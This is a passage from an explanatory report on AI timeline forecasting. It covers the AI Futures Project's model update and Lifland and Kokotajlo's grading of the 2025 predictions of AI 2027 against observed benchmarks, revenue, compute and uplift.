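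The update moved the overall dates only slightly earlier, but it changed the model and what the forecast means. The simulation now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before it benefits from better software, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. An early research-taste evaluation by P-Zero Research led Lifland to raise his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. The group also clarified that its dates hold only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the modelers had previously assumed this, but their supplementary notes had implied the opposite. The condition makes the forecast more precise but harder to refute, since anyone can attribute a late arrival to regulation or caution. As of early October 2026, the AI Futures Project had published no later revision.

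### Scoring AI 2027

The group also compared *AI 2027* with reality, partly as another forecasting method. If events follow the story but more slowly, a forecaster can stretch the remaining chapters by the same factor. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the story's pace. The individual results varied widely:

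| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | A typical run of the 2025 model that matches the story | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The same time horizon data score 0.66 instead of 1.04 when measured against the mistaken curve on the original website. The uplift from AI was well behind the story's pace, mainly because the two forecasters had since lowered their estimate of its starting level. Kokotajlo explained that the slope was close to what they had expected but the whole line had shifted down. Uplift matters most for takeoff because the story depends on AI speeding up its own development, but nobody can observe it directly.

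The overall figure depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category so that computing power wouldn't dominate. This is a reasonable choice, and it lowered their score, but they made it after seeing both results. In the story, full automation of coding starts at about the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 58% of that pace it would start in spring 2028, and at 84% in spring 2027. They also ran the 65% pace through the AI Futures Model, where computing power and staff grow more slowly in later years, and got a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

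In August the estimate rose to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75%, which puts an automated coder in mid-2027. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the group had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts that it had missed and the late-2025 compute forecasts. The modelers also reported that China's government hadn't consolidated its AI industry by mid-2026, although the story had predicted it would, and that the story's least accurate forecast was of how much the public would care about AI.

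Outsiders would also have trouble grading some of the predictions. One reader of the February report noted that the story's claims about whether its AIs are aligned with human aims can't be checked until something goes wrong. The scored period ends before the disputed acceleration. A steady pace of 65% or 75% describes progress while people still do most of the research, and stretching the later chapters by the same factor assumes that the acceleration will have the same shape, only later. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say confidently whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

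Good benchmark scores wouldn't necessarily persuade people who expect human-level AI later to move their dates forward. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI late, because they think benchmarks reveal little about it. It gives Lifland and the company Mechanize as an example of forecasters whose timelines differ for this reason.
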